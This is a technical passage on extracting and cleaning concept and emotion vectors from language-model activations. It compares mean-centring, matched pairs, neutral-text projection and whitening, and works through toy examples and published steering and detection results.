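### Broad corpora and lists of words

Some concepts, such as fantasy fiction, have no obvious opposite or sibling concepts. For these, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* proposes subtracting the mean activation on a sample of general training text. This removes the offset but keeps every other difference between the target texts and the corpus, such as the past tense if all the fantasy stories use it.

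The paper reports that, without the subtraction, the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL all pointed most strongly to the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the top words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", and those for sports included "victorious" and "cheering".

Centring also improved steering, but not at every layer. One test used vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, without seeing any examples of it. In layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, mean accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. The researchers had expected centring to help most in layers where activations are most anisotropic, but differences in anisotropy didn't appear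 to predict the benefit. They did not determine why it varied between layers.

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) ran a similar comparison on GPT-J, using the best layer and settings for each method, so a lucky choice of layer doesn't explain the benefit of centring. Centring raised accuracy from 32.0% to 63.9% on naming capital cities, from 20.5% to 31.2% on antonyms, and from 93.2% to 95.0% on capitalising words.

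All of these comparisons use no subtraction as the baseline, so they give no reason to prefer a broad corpus to a closer reference. The closest test is the mean-centring paper's experiment on steering GPT-2 Small away from toxic continuations. A mean-centred vector from a set of "loving" texts reduced toxicity more than the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". But the first vector came from a whole dataset and the second from a pair of words, so the reference was not the only difference.

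A short list of unrelated words can substitute for a corpus and takes little compute to process. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used one to make vectors for single words. The prompt asks the model to tell the user about a word, and Lindsey recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. He averaged these activations over 100 baseline words, including "desks", "gondolas" and "justice", and subtracted the mean from the activation for each of 50 concept words. Only the word changes between prompts, so the subtraction removes the prompt's effect along with the offset.

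Subtracting the baseline removes little of what a concept word shares with related words. The baseline includes a few emotional words, such as "anger", "courage" and "laughter", but each has a weight of only 1%, so the vector for "sadness", one of the 50 concept words, keeps nearly all of its general sense of emotion. Similarly, because the baseline consists of common nouns, many of them plural, a vector for "Plato" would still largely reflect that the word is a person's name. Before comparing several vectors of the same kind, it would make sense to subtract their mean as well.

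Lindsey added the vectors to Claude models' activations while asking the models whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. The correct answers show that the vectors contain information about the word, but the rate also depends on how well the models can report on their own activations, so it doesn't measure how clean the vectors are.

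Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used Lindsey's 100 words but averaged over each word's own tokens instead of reading a later position. They did this because they studied early layers of Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes both text and images, and in those layers most of the information about a word is still at the word itself. They avoided contrasting prompts because peculiarities of the prompts could get into the vector. For example, subtracting a prompt that denies talking about weddings from one that claims to would leave the negation in the vector, while the word "weddings" appears in both prompts and partly cancels.

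The vectors were tested by generating images whose activations aligned with them and asking GPT-5 to identify the pictures. When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons at layer 1. Without that hint, it reliably recognised only animals. The vectors evidently contain specific content, but we can't tell from the recognition rates how much of that is due to the choice of baseline.

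### Matched pairs and the answer-letter problem

The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out, so sorting existing texts into pairs leaves the vector unchanged. Writing the texts in pairs helps because both sides then have the same topics, characters and length, and their random variation largely cancels.

In the toy model, two independent sets of 50 texts give the difference on axis 1 a standard error of 2. If the members of each pair have a correlation of 0.9 on that axis, the standard error becomes

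√(2 · 100 · (1 − 0.9) / 50) ≈ 0.63

Unmatched texts would need to be ten times as numerous to get the same precision.

Matching can be combined with a sibling mean. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) does this for words printed on pictures. Each word appears on 96 backgrounds, and each picture is paired with a copy in which the lettering is scrambled. Taking the average difference between the two versions removes the effect of the background and much of the effect of having such marks on the picture. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary then removes what all words have in common, such as the presence of legible text.

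The best-studied failure of matched pairs occurs with multiple-choice questions. Researchers usually put two options, A and B, in the prompt, append the letter of one answer or the other, and record the activation at that letter. If the answer showing the behaviour is always A, the vector is largely "A minus B". Making A that answer in exactly half of the pairs removes this difference, w, because it contributes +w in one half and −w in the other, which average to zero. Assigning the letters by coin flip usually doesn't cancel w completely. With 250 pairs, one letter typically exceeds the other by √250 ≈ 16 pairs, which leaves about 6% of w in the vector.

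In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced the letters in this way and tested 40 datasets on two older chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Steering still worked better for some behaviours when the wanted answer was A, and for others when it was B. Datasets with yes-or-no answers showed a similar difference, usually in favour of "Yes". In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way.

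Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors encoded such spurious factors instead of the behaviour. That is possible, but balancing should have removed any constant letter component from the average. The model may instead respond differently to the same steering vector depending on which letter it would have to produce. No choice of reference texts would fix that, so reporting steering results separately for each letter is useful even when the training pairs are balanced.

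Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later found the same unreliability in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, where they steered Llama2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets. About a third of all samples moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Steering worked better where the individual pair differences pointed the same way as their average, which partly explains the unreliability. The longer follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also reports this relationship.

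The mean cosine between the pair differences and the final vector is therefore a useful check, and it depends on how the texts are paired. If a sad story about a dog is paired with a neutral story about a bank, their difference also reflects the change of topic, which lowers the mean cosine even though the average vector is the same under any pairing. However, a high mean cosine doesn't prove that the vector captures only the concept. If every concept text is longer than its partner, length pushes all the differences in the same direction and raises the mean cosine.

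### How far extraction choices move the vector

Braun and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the questions the same. Their seven formats differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction and whether it included five worked examples. Vectors from the same samples in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because redrawing samples of 200 to 500 examples within one format gave cosines above 0.99.

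Yet no format clearly steered better than the others. Apparently, directions that barely overlap can shift the answers by similar amounts on average, so successful steering with one direction doesn't show that it is the only direction for a behaviour.

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured how such choices affect the relations between concepts. For each model, Jeong computed the cosines between the vectors for 21 emotion categories, including neutral. Jeong then compared sets of vectors by the rank correlation between their tables of cosines. When the extraction procedure was the same, the tables from five model families were similar, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92.

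Changing the procedure within one model did far more damage. Jeong compared two ways of extracting vectors from text that the model generates. They differed in eight respects:

- the number of prompts
- the number of samples
- random or deterministic generation
- the maximum length
- the token position
- the layer
- the chat template
- whether the reference was neutral text or the mean over all emotions

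The two resulting tables had a correlation of 0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B. On these figures, changing the procedure alters the table much more than changing the model does.

The experiment changed all eight choices at once, in only two models, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the reference. The paper's text and figure are inconsistent about whether one of the two runs used reduced numerical precision. That matters because going from 16-bit to 8-bit precision, with everything else the same, lowered the correlation to 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic seems safe, because Hollowell compared it with 32-bit on a subset of the emotion stories and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 for every vector.

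The choice of reference could still explain much of the disagreement. Replacing a sibling mean with a neutral mean adds the same vector to every emotion vector, which can raise all the cosines and change their order. One of Jeong's procedures also used only ten neutral stories, and any sampling error in their mean shifts every emotion vector equally. On axis 1 of the toy model, the standard error of a ten-text mean is √(100/10) ≈ 3.2, more than the length of the concept component.

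Hollowell's replication is encouraging. Hollowell followed the published choices of Sofroniew and colleagues but used Gemma 2 27B instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found a similar arrangement of emotions. The first two principal components of the emotion vectors explained 26.7% and 13.4% of their variance, compared with about 27% and 14% in the original. Disagreement between two studies of emotion vectors is therefore hard to interpret unless their procedures match.

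### Building a matched set

The first step is to list everything besides the concept that could distinguish the two sets. For stories, this includes topic, length, punctuation, tense, narrator, setting, typical vocabulary and the model that wrote them. For questions, it also includes the prompt template and the answer letter. To find more differences, one can mix the texts together and ask someone who doesn't know the concept how they would sort them.

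The two versions of each text should then match on those properties. The same generator should write both from one outline, with the same characters and events and about the same number of tokens. Every topic should appear equally often on each side. Averaging should skip the opening, before the concept appears. Hollowell, following the original study, averaged from the 50th token onward.

Neutral texts can match the concept texts too closely. If the neutral version of a frightening story keeps the racing heart and the urge to run, subtracting its activations removes part of the fear concept. A researcher has to decide in advance which of these features belong to the concept.

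The next step is to measure how the sets still differ. Lengths and punctuation counts can be compared in minutes. A classifier trained only on word counts measures how easily vocabulary separates the sets, and its most heavily weighted words often point to a confound that nobody listed. Some of those words will belong to the concept, so the texts may still be usable if the classifier performs well, but the final test will then need texts without the heavily weighted words.

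Finally, recompute the vector with another reference set and see whether it moves. For the same concept texts and two references, R and S,

v_R − v_S = μ_S − μ_R

Replacing one reference set with another changes the concept vector by an amount that depends only on those two sets. In the toy model, the vectors (2, 4, 3) and (2, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.67, and their difference, (0, 4, 0), lies entirely on the style axis. In a real model the axes have no labels, but a researcher can read the texts that project most strongly onto the difference. It helps to change one property at a time. Sampling noise also changes the vector, so it helps to compare the cosine with the cosine between vectors computed from two random halves of the data.

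A vector that stays the same across different reference sets will still be wrong if all the sets have the same flaw, for instance if they are all in the third person while the concept texts are in the first.

Both toy vectors also contain the same 2 units along axis 1, and changing the style of the reference texts could not have removed them. Fifty well-matched pairs would probably have left less than 1 unit. When new texts are too expensive, the remaining option is to remove the axis 1 component from the vector itself.

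## Removing the main directions of neutral text

Neutral projection takes a concept vector and removes its components along the directions in which neutral text varies most. The only extra data it needs are activations from texts that don't express the concept. All-but-the-Top does much the same for word embeddings, but it computes its directions from the whole set of embeddings. Neutral projection excludes the concept texts from this computation because some of the resulting directions could represent the concept itself. If the directions were computed from emotional stories, for example, some of the leading ones would probably represent emotion, and removing them would delete part of what the researcher wants to isolate.

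### The procedure

For a concept vector v from one layer, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a set of neutral texts and record the activations at the same layer.
2. Subtract the mean of those activations from each one.
3. Compute the principal components of the result and each component's share of the variance.
4. Add up the shares from the largest down, and stop at the first k components that together reach a chosen threshold, commonly 50%.
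5. Make these k components, each scaled to length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and compute v′ = v − UUᵀv.

Uᵀv is a list of k numbers, the projections of v onto the k components, and multiplying it by U turns the list back into a vector. Written out,

v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − … − (v·pₖ)pₖ

The squared length of v falls by the fraction o₁ + … + oₖ, the sum of v's overlaps with the removed components. Without step 2, the first component would mostly represent the shared offset and could reach the threshold alone. The projection would then leave much of the variation that makes a detector noisy.

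In the running example, the components are the three axes, which account for 95.2%, 3.8% and 1.0% of the neutral variance. Any threshold up to 95%, including 50%, removes only axis 1. A 99% threshold removes axes 1 and 2.

| Components removed | Vector | Cosine with the concept axis | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 4, 3) | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| 1 | (0, 4, 3) | 0.60 | 2.93 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 3) | 1.00 | 3.00 |

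Removing axis 1 more than doubles the separation score, because the standard deviation falls from 4.04 to √((4²·4 + 3²·1)/25) ≈ 1.71 while the gap between the means shrinks only slightly, from 5.39 to 5. The direction hardly improves, because style is still its largest part. A text with the style of the concept texts but without the concept now scores 3.2 above the neutral mean, while a text with the concept in a neutral style scores only 1.8 above it. The detector therefore still responds more to style than to the concept.

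Removing the second component corrects the direction completely but raises the separation score by only 0.07, so that score alone gives almost no reason to prefer one of the last two rows to the other.

### Cleaning the vector or the activations

The matrix UUᵀ is symmetric, so cleaning the vector has the same effect on a dot product as cleaning the activation:

h·v′ = h·(v − UUᵀv) = (h − UUᵀh)·v

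A text with the full concept and a generic component 10 units above average has the activation (60, 0, 3). Its dot product with the raw vector is 129, compared with 100 for the neutral mean, but 20 of the 29 units of difference come from axis 1. With the cleaned vector (0, 4, 3), the text's dot product is 9 and the neutral mean's is 0. Removing axis 1 from the activation instead gives (0, 0, 3), whose dot product with the raw vector is also 9. A monitoring system can therefore store the cleaned vector and apply it to unmodified activations, with no extra computation for each token.

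The equality does not hold for cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the activation. The activation (60, 0, 3) has a length of about 60, nearly all of it along axis 1, so its cosine with the cleaned vector is only 0.03. Removing axis 1 from the activation too raises the cosine to 0.60. Scoring texts by cosine therefore calls for cleaning both the vector and the activation.

The equality also fails for steering. Adding v′ to an activation leaves its generic components unchanged, whereas cleaning the activation before adding v would remove them. The model may depend on those components, since zeroing massive activations damaged it.

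### The construction of Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from 1,200 stories per emotion, spread evenly over 100 topics. They averaged activations from the 50th token onward and subtracted the mean across emotions. Hollowell later copied these steps. For the last step, neutral projection, Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of them to explain 50% of the variance, and projected them out of every emotion vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

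The neutral transcripts were conversations in which a person asks an AI assistant for help. Hollowell reprints the prompt used to generate them, which specifies a mix of programming, factual, work and how-to questions. It rules out any expression of feeling on either side, including gratitude, enthusiasm and polite openings such as "Great question!".

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the cleaned vectors' strongest responses in the training stories were mostly on passages that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. A confound that runs through a whole story, such as its narrator or tense, would have produced a more even response, but a confound confined to the same passages could have produced this pattern. Vocabulary about the body is one possible confound of this kind, because the writing prompt included instructions to convey emotions through physical sensations and body language.

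The researchers note that their qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors, which fits the study's design. The stories covered the same topics for every emotion, and averaging 1,200 stories reduces sampling noise by a factor of about 35, so the raw vectors probably had only small accidental components along the noisy directions. Small components are enough to cause the token-to-token fluctuations that the projection reduced, but they are much less likely to change which emotions have similar vectors.

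### Raw and cleaned vectors in Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their neutral transcripts, so Hollowell rebuilt the set for the replication in Gemma 2 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 500 dialogues from the original prompt, five on each of the 100 story topics, and Hollowell screened them for emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues did not state how they applied the cleanup across layers, so Hollowell computed separate components at each layer.

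The projection removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance (their total squared length). A vector that lost exactly that share would have a cosine of √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with its raw version, so the directions moved only moderately. The loss is still far larger than chance would give. In Gemma's 4,608 dimensions, removing k components takes away an average of k/4,608 of a random direction's squared length, so an 18% loss would require removing about 830 components. The averages of 500 dialogues have at most 499. Emotion vectors therefore lie disproportionately along directions in which neutral dialogue varies. This could be contamination, or the model could use some of the same directions for emotion and for ordinary content.

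Hollowell compared the emotion vectors with human ratings from 1977, which were available for 45 of the 171 emotions. The comparison used a second principal component analysis, this time of all 171 vectors, to check whether the first component follows valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second follows arousal (how agitated or calm it is). Hollowell also repeated the construction on the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors for each token before any layer processes them, and checked whether a vector's length correlates with valence.

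| Correlation | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, first component with human valence ratings | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Layer 31, second component with human arousal ratings | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Layer 31, vector length with the valence component | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Input embeddings, first component with valence ratings | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Input embeddings, second component with arousal ratings | 0.282 | 0.179 |

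At layer 31, the cleanup raised every correlation by at most 0.05. Hollowell's 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. Hollowell gives no interval for the difference between the raw and cleaned correlations, but it should be narrower because both use the same 45 emotions. In the embeddings, the valence correlation rose by 0.10 and the arousal correlation fell by 0.10. The fall could mean that the raw arousal correlation came from a confound, or that the projection removed real information about arousal. For the embeddings, Hollowell treats the raw correlations as primary because they depend on fewer assumptions.

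Keeping both the raw and the cleaned vectors helped to settle a disagreement. Sun and colleagues had studied emotions in Llama and Qwen models and found that no single component tracked arousal well. Hollowell did find an arousal component in Gemma, and the cleanup had not produced it, since the correlation with arousal was 0.62 in the raw vectors. The number of emotions mattered more. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, as many as Sun and colleagues used, the median correlation fell to 0.43.

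### Detection in two Qwen models

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they compared raw and cleaned vectors in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They took 7,417 texts from GoEmotions, a collection of short online comments labelled by emotion, and computed vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Each vector was the mean for one emotion minus the average of the other seven means. They computed the projection from 12,810 separate comments labelled neutral, with a 50% threshold.

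They then measured how well each vector separated comments expressing its emotion from the others in a held-out set of 879. The average AUROC across all layers and all eight emotions rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. If the scores in the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.616 would correspond to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the group means, and 0.883 to about 1.7.

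This happens because almost all the neutral variance lies along one component. At the layers the researchers selected for their later tests, that component held 99.74% of the variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger. If the total neutral variance is 1 and only 1% of a vector's squared length lies along a component with 99.74% of the variance, that part adds 0.01 × 0.9974 ≈ 0.010 to the variance of the scores. The other 99% of the squared length can add at most 0.0026, the combined variance of all other directions. The 1% therefore supplies at least 79% of the noise, so deleting it removes most of the noise but barely changes the vector.

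The component probably reflects massive activations and differences in comment length, although Khan and colleagues did not test this. They averaged over all ordinary tokens in each comment. One displaced token shifts a short text's average more than a long one's, so differences in length alone could create very large variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan had found a nearly identical PC1 share, 99.9%, in a larger model of the same family. If this explanation is right, leaving the displaced tokens out of the averages would have produced much of the same improvement.

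It would also help explain why the cleanup had so much less effect in Gemma. Hollowell skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, and massive activations are most common at the start of a text. The two studies also measured different things. Hollowell compared the arrangement of the emotion vectors with human ratings, but did not compare how well raw and cleaned vectors work as detectors.

### Steering and trained probes

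To steer the model, Khan and colleagues computed a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of the four pleasant ones. They added or subtracted this direction at every token of a text while the model judged whether the text was positive or negative. At the highest strength, the change was 5% of the activation's length. The score for each text was the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", and the response is half the difference in this score between adding and subtracting the direction.

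The table shows the responses at that strength and each direction's cosine similarity with a sentiment direction that the researchers computed from labelled positive and negative texts.

| Model and texts | Cosine, raw | Cosine, cleaned | Response, raw | Response, cleaned | Largest response of 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
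| 3B, film reviews | 0.232 | 0.551 | 0.342 | 1.208 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.187 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.166 | 0.664 | 0.276 | 1.214 | 0.590 |

The cleaned direction had a larger effect than all 50 random directions in every case, including at the two lower strengths. The raw direction had a larger effect than the typical random direction, but never a larger effect than the strongest one. A response of 0.799 multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 2.2, and a response of 0.101 multiplies them by about 1.1.

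Scaling accounts for most of the difference. Khan and colleagues gave all the directions the same length before adding them, so if most of the raw direction lies along PC1, adding it moves the activations mostly along PC1 and only slightly along valence. The raw responses were 13–28% as large as the cleaned ones. If moving along PC1 had no effect on the answer, more than 90% of the raw direction's squared length would have to lie along PC1 to explain this ratio. That estimate is rough because PC1 may have some effect of its own, but the very low raw cosines also suggest that valence was a minor part of the raw direction.

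Khan and colleagues chose the layers for this comparison by how well the cleaned vectors detected emotions, so the raw vectors might have done somewhat better at other layers. The detection figures don't have this problem because they average over all layers.

With trained probes, however, accuracy was slightly lower for the cleaned vectors in all four cases. Khan and colleagues projected each text onto the eight emotion vectors and trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum followed by a yes-or-no decision, to predict sentiment from the eight scores. For the 3B model, accuracy with the cleaned vectors was 78.2% instead of 79.1% on film reviews and 90.1% instead of 90.7% on tweets.

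A trained probe can cancel generic variation even if the vectors have not been cleaned first. In the toy model, the raw vector is (2, 4, 3) and the vector for the opposite concept is (2, 4, −3). Scores on both vectors fluctuate by the same amount with axis 1, so a probe that subtracts one score from the other reads along (0, 0, 6), where the generic variation and the style have both cancelled. Similarly, a regression on eight scores that share a single source of noise can find weights that cancel it. The probe is limited by the space that the eight vectors span, which cleaning changed little. In the 0.5B model, this space contained 49.5% of the squared length of the film-review sentiment direction before cleaning and 50.2% after. In the 3B model, it contained 40.9% before and 40.5% after.

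Cancellation learned on one kind of text might fail on another, where the generic component behaves differently. Khan and colleagues have some evidence on this from classifiers that combined the eight scores with the model's own sentiment judgement. They trained these on film reviews or tweets and applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon product reviews. In all four comparisons, the accuracies with raw and cleaned vectors were within 0.3 percentage points. The model's own judgement was already more than 92% accurate on these reviews, so the emotion scores could do little harm.

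Neutral projection therefore matters most when a single vector must work without further training, as in a simple detector or in steering. Removing the whole emotion space from the activations also lowered sentiment accuracy less when the vectors were clean. In the 3B model on film reviews, accuracy fell by 0.3 points instead of 4.2. However, the two removals changed the activations by different amounts, and a fair comparison would need to change them by the same amount.

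### Setting the threshold

The 50% threshold is a convention. Hollowell kept it because the original study used it, and Khan and colleagues say they ran no full comparison of thresholds. At their selected layers, any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed the same single component.

The number of directions that a given variance threshold removes depends heavily on which tokens are in the sample. In Delisle and Tan's measurements for GPT-2, PC1 held 96.7% of the variance over all tokens, so a 50% threshold removes one direction. When the first position was excluded, PC1 held only 3.9%. No later component can hold more than the first, so reaching 50% would take at least 13 components, and probably many more. For Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share fell to 2.9%, which makes the minimum 18. A 50% threshold therefore removes only the massive-activation direction and leaves topic and style intact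 if the sample includes unusual tokens, but otherwise it removes many directions that may represent content.

It makes sense to exclude the unusual tokens first and then choose k by comparing each component's overlap with v to how much removing it lowers the standard deviation of the projections, measured on neutral texts that were not used to compute the components. In the toy model, removing axis 1 takes away 14% of the squared length of v and lowers the standard deviation from 4.04 to 1.71, which is easy to justify. Removing axis 2 takes away another 55% and lowers the standard deviation from 1.71 to 1. Before removing a component that makes up more than half of the vector, it helps to read the neutral texts that project most strongly onto it in either direction.

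Papers should report k and the removed share as well as the threshold. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* applies the 50% rule to vectors from both stories and images, then rescales each cleaned vector to length 1. Rescaling makes vectors easier to compare, but a vector that lost 1% of its length then has the same length as one that lost 90%, so the removed share can no longer be read from the vectors' lengths.

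### How many neutral texts, and of what kind

After centring, n activations sum to zero, so they have at most n − 1 principal components. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used the smallest neutral set among these studies in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, where they looked for emotion vectors in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They averaged the activations over each of 40 neutral stories, which allows at most 39 components.

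Forty texts can be enough to find one dominant direction, but they give poor estimates of the others, because the components that explain half of the variance among 40 stories will explain less of the variance among other stories. If no direction dominates and the estimated components are close to random with respect to v, removing 20 of them in a model with 4,096 dimensions removes only about 0.5% of v's squared length. In that case, using too few texts would make the cleanup ineffective more often than harmful. One can check the estimates by computing v′ separately with each half of the neutral set and comparing the results.

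Van der Ben and colleagues report results only for cleaned vectors. Comparing these with the raw vectors at each layer would help to show whether the projection missed a generic direction. They correlated the first component of the 171 emotion vectors with human valence ratings at every layer. In Apertus-8B, from layer 2 to layer 8, the correlation stayed between 0.0151 and 0.0154 with stories by Apertus, and at 0.0894 or 0.0895 with stories by Gemma. It rose above 0.6 only around layers 20 to 22. They conclude that valence is absent from the early layers. But a correlation that varies by no more than 0.0003 over seven layers suggests that the first component was a fixed quantity that passed through those layers unchanged. Massive activations behave like this, and the averages would have included them because they covered every token. Valence might have been present in a lower-ranking component.

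Their construction also differs from the original in that they describe applying the projection directly to the emotion means, without first subtracting the average over emotions. This should not harm their correlations with valence, because principal component analysis normally subtracts that average anyway. But it would distort cosines between the vectors, since each vector still contains whatever part of the average lies outside the removed components.

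The kind of neutral text matters because the projection can remove only variation that the neutral set contains. Assistant dialogues vary between code and prose, or between short factual answers and long explanations. Stories vary in narrator, setting and tense. If sad stories happen to have more first-person narrators, components from assistant dialogues may not include a direction for narration, and the projection would then fail to remove the confound. Neutral stories would probably supply that direction, but it is hard to write a story in which nobody feels anything, and traces of emotion in the neutral set could cause the projection to remove part of the concept direction too.

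The choice of neutral text should also depend on where the vector will be used. A monitor for assistant conversations has to work despite the variation among them, so neutral dialogues are a sensible source of components to remove, even if the concept texts were stories. Balancing the stories is a better way to handle confounds among them.

### Components from tokens or from whole texts

A researcher can compute the components from individual tokens or from one average per text, and this choice can change how the directions rank. Suppose activations vary along one direction with each token's punctuation or part of speech, with a variance of 100, and along another only with the text's topic, with a variance of 4. Components computed from individual tokens would rank the grammatical direction first. Averaging over 100 tokens per text would reduce its variance to about 1, if the tokens vary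 independently, but leave the topic variance at 4, so the topic direction would rank first.

Khan et al. and van der Ben et al. both computed the components from activations averaged over each text, which suits tests that score whole texts. If a monitor scores each token separately, these components can miss much of the noise in its inputs. The components should come from the same kind of activations that the vector will score.

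### When the projection deletes the concept

Neutral projection treats every high-variance direction as generic. This works when the neutral text is neutral with respect to the concept. But many concepts, including sentiment, formality and certainty, vary a good deal in ordinary text, so the leading component of a neutral set may largely represent the concept itself. Khan and colleagues mention the risk that their own cleanup discards information about sentiment.

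If neutral text in the toy model had a variance of 20 along the concept axis instead of 1, the total variance would be 124. Axis 1 would account for 80.6% of it, the concept axis for 16.1%, and the style axis for 3.2%. A 90% threshold would then remove both axis 1 and the concept axis, leaving a vector that contains only style.

| Components removed | Vector | Cosine with the concept axis | Separation score |
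|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 4, 3) | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 1 | (0, 4, 3) | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | (0, 4, 0) | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The separation score improves at every step, including the one that deletes the concept. The pure concept axis would score 3/√20 ≈ 0.67, less than any vector in the table. Tuning the threshold to maximise separation on texts with the original confound would select the style vector.

The best protection is to screen the neutral texts for the concept, as Hollowell did for emotion. It also helps to score held-out texts along each component of the removed part, UUᵀv. In this version of the toy model, concept and reference texts differ by 2/10 = 0.2 standard deviations along axis 1 and by 0.67 along the concept axis, so the second component clearly distinguishes the two sets. To find out whether the concept or a confound causes this difference, the researcher has to use texts in which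 the suspected confound is equally common in both sets. If the sets still differ along a removed component, the projection has probably deleted part of the concept.

No value of k fixes the vector in this example. Removing one component leaves mostly style, removing two leaves only style, and removing all three leaves nothing. Neutral text varies more along the concept direction than along the style confound, so a method that removes components in order of that variance removes the concept before the confound.

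## Whitening, contrastive components and concept erasure

Neutral projection either deletes a component of the concept vector or leaves it untouched, and in the last example no choice of k was right. Whitening is a gentler alternative. It keeps every component but shrinks each one according to how much neutral text varies along it:

w = Σ⁻¹v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the neutral activations, a table of how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. In terms of the principal components, the formula divides the part of v along component k by that component's variance:

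w = (v·p₁/λ₁)p₁ + (v·p₂/λ₂)p₂ + … + (v·p_d/λ_d)p_d

In the running example the variances are 100, 4 and 1, so dividing by them turns (2, 4, 3) into (0.02, 1, 3). The cosine with the concept axis rises from 0.56 to 0.95, and the separation score rises from 1.33 to 3.61. A text with the concept in a neutral style now scores 2.8 above the neutral mean, and a text with only the style scores 1.3 above it. With the raw vector, the text with only the style scored higher.

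Σ⁻¹v is the direction with the highest separation score for these texts. The pure concept axis scores only 3.00. The whitened vector scores higher because it also uses style, which helps to tell these concept texts from neutral ones. Whitening therefore reduces noise, but it reduces a confound only if neutral text varies a lot along it. If neutral text has a variance of 20 on the concept axis, as in the last example of neutral projection, the whitened vector is (0.02, 1, 0.15) and its cosine with the concept axis is 0.15.

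Matched reference texts solve the part of the problem that whitening does not. With references in the same style, the raw vector was (2, 0, 3). Whitening turns it into (0.02, 0, 3), which points almost exactly along the concept axis.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, uses the same formula but estimates Σ by pooling the variation within the concept texts with the variation within the reference texts. If both sets follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no classifier can do better on average. Estimating Σ from neutral text alone is more practical when there are few concept texts.

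### When texts are fewer than dimensions

The formula needs the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist when Σ is estimated from too few texts. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the activations from 500 texts vary along at most 499 directions. The estimated variance along the other 3,597 is exactly zero because the sample is small, not because of the model, and inverting Σ would require dividing by those zeros.

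Whitening can still be unreliable with more texts than dimensions, because the smallest variances are underestimated. Suppose the true variance along some direction is 1 but the estimate is 0.01, and sampling noise has given v a component of 0.2 in that direction. Whitening turns that 0.2 into 20, far more than the 3 on the concept axis.

The usual remedy is to blend the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

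Σ_reg = (1 − γ)Σ + γ·s·I

I is the identity matrix, s is the average variance per dimension, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives plain whitening, and setting γ = 1 gives the direction of the raw vector.

Massive activations can weaken this remedy too. In the toy model s is 105/3 = 35, nearly all of it from axis 1. Blending in only 10% adds 3.5 to every variance, more than the concept axis's entire variance, and the cosine with that axis drops from 0.95 to 0.77. In a real model where one direction holds 99% of the variance, a small γ could undo most of the whitening. It is better to exclude the unusual tokens first, then choose γ on texts not used to estimate Σ.

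### Reading a signal and producing it

A whitened vector is built to read the concept, so it isn't necessarily a good direction to add to the activations. In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between a filter, the set of weights that best reads a signal from noisy measurements, and a pattern, which describes how the measurements change with the signal.

Suppose a concept adds 3 to dimension A of an activation and nothing to dimension B. Both dimensions share a fluctuation with variance 100, and each has its own independent noise with variance 1. Dimension A alone has a separation score of 3/√101 ≈ 0.30. Subtracting B from A cancels the shared fluctuation and raises the score to 3/√2 ≈ 2.1, so the best filter is close to (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the concept changes only A.

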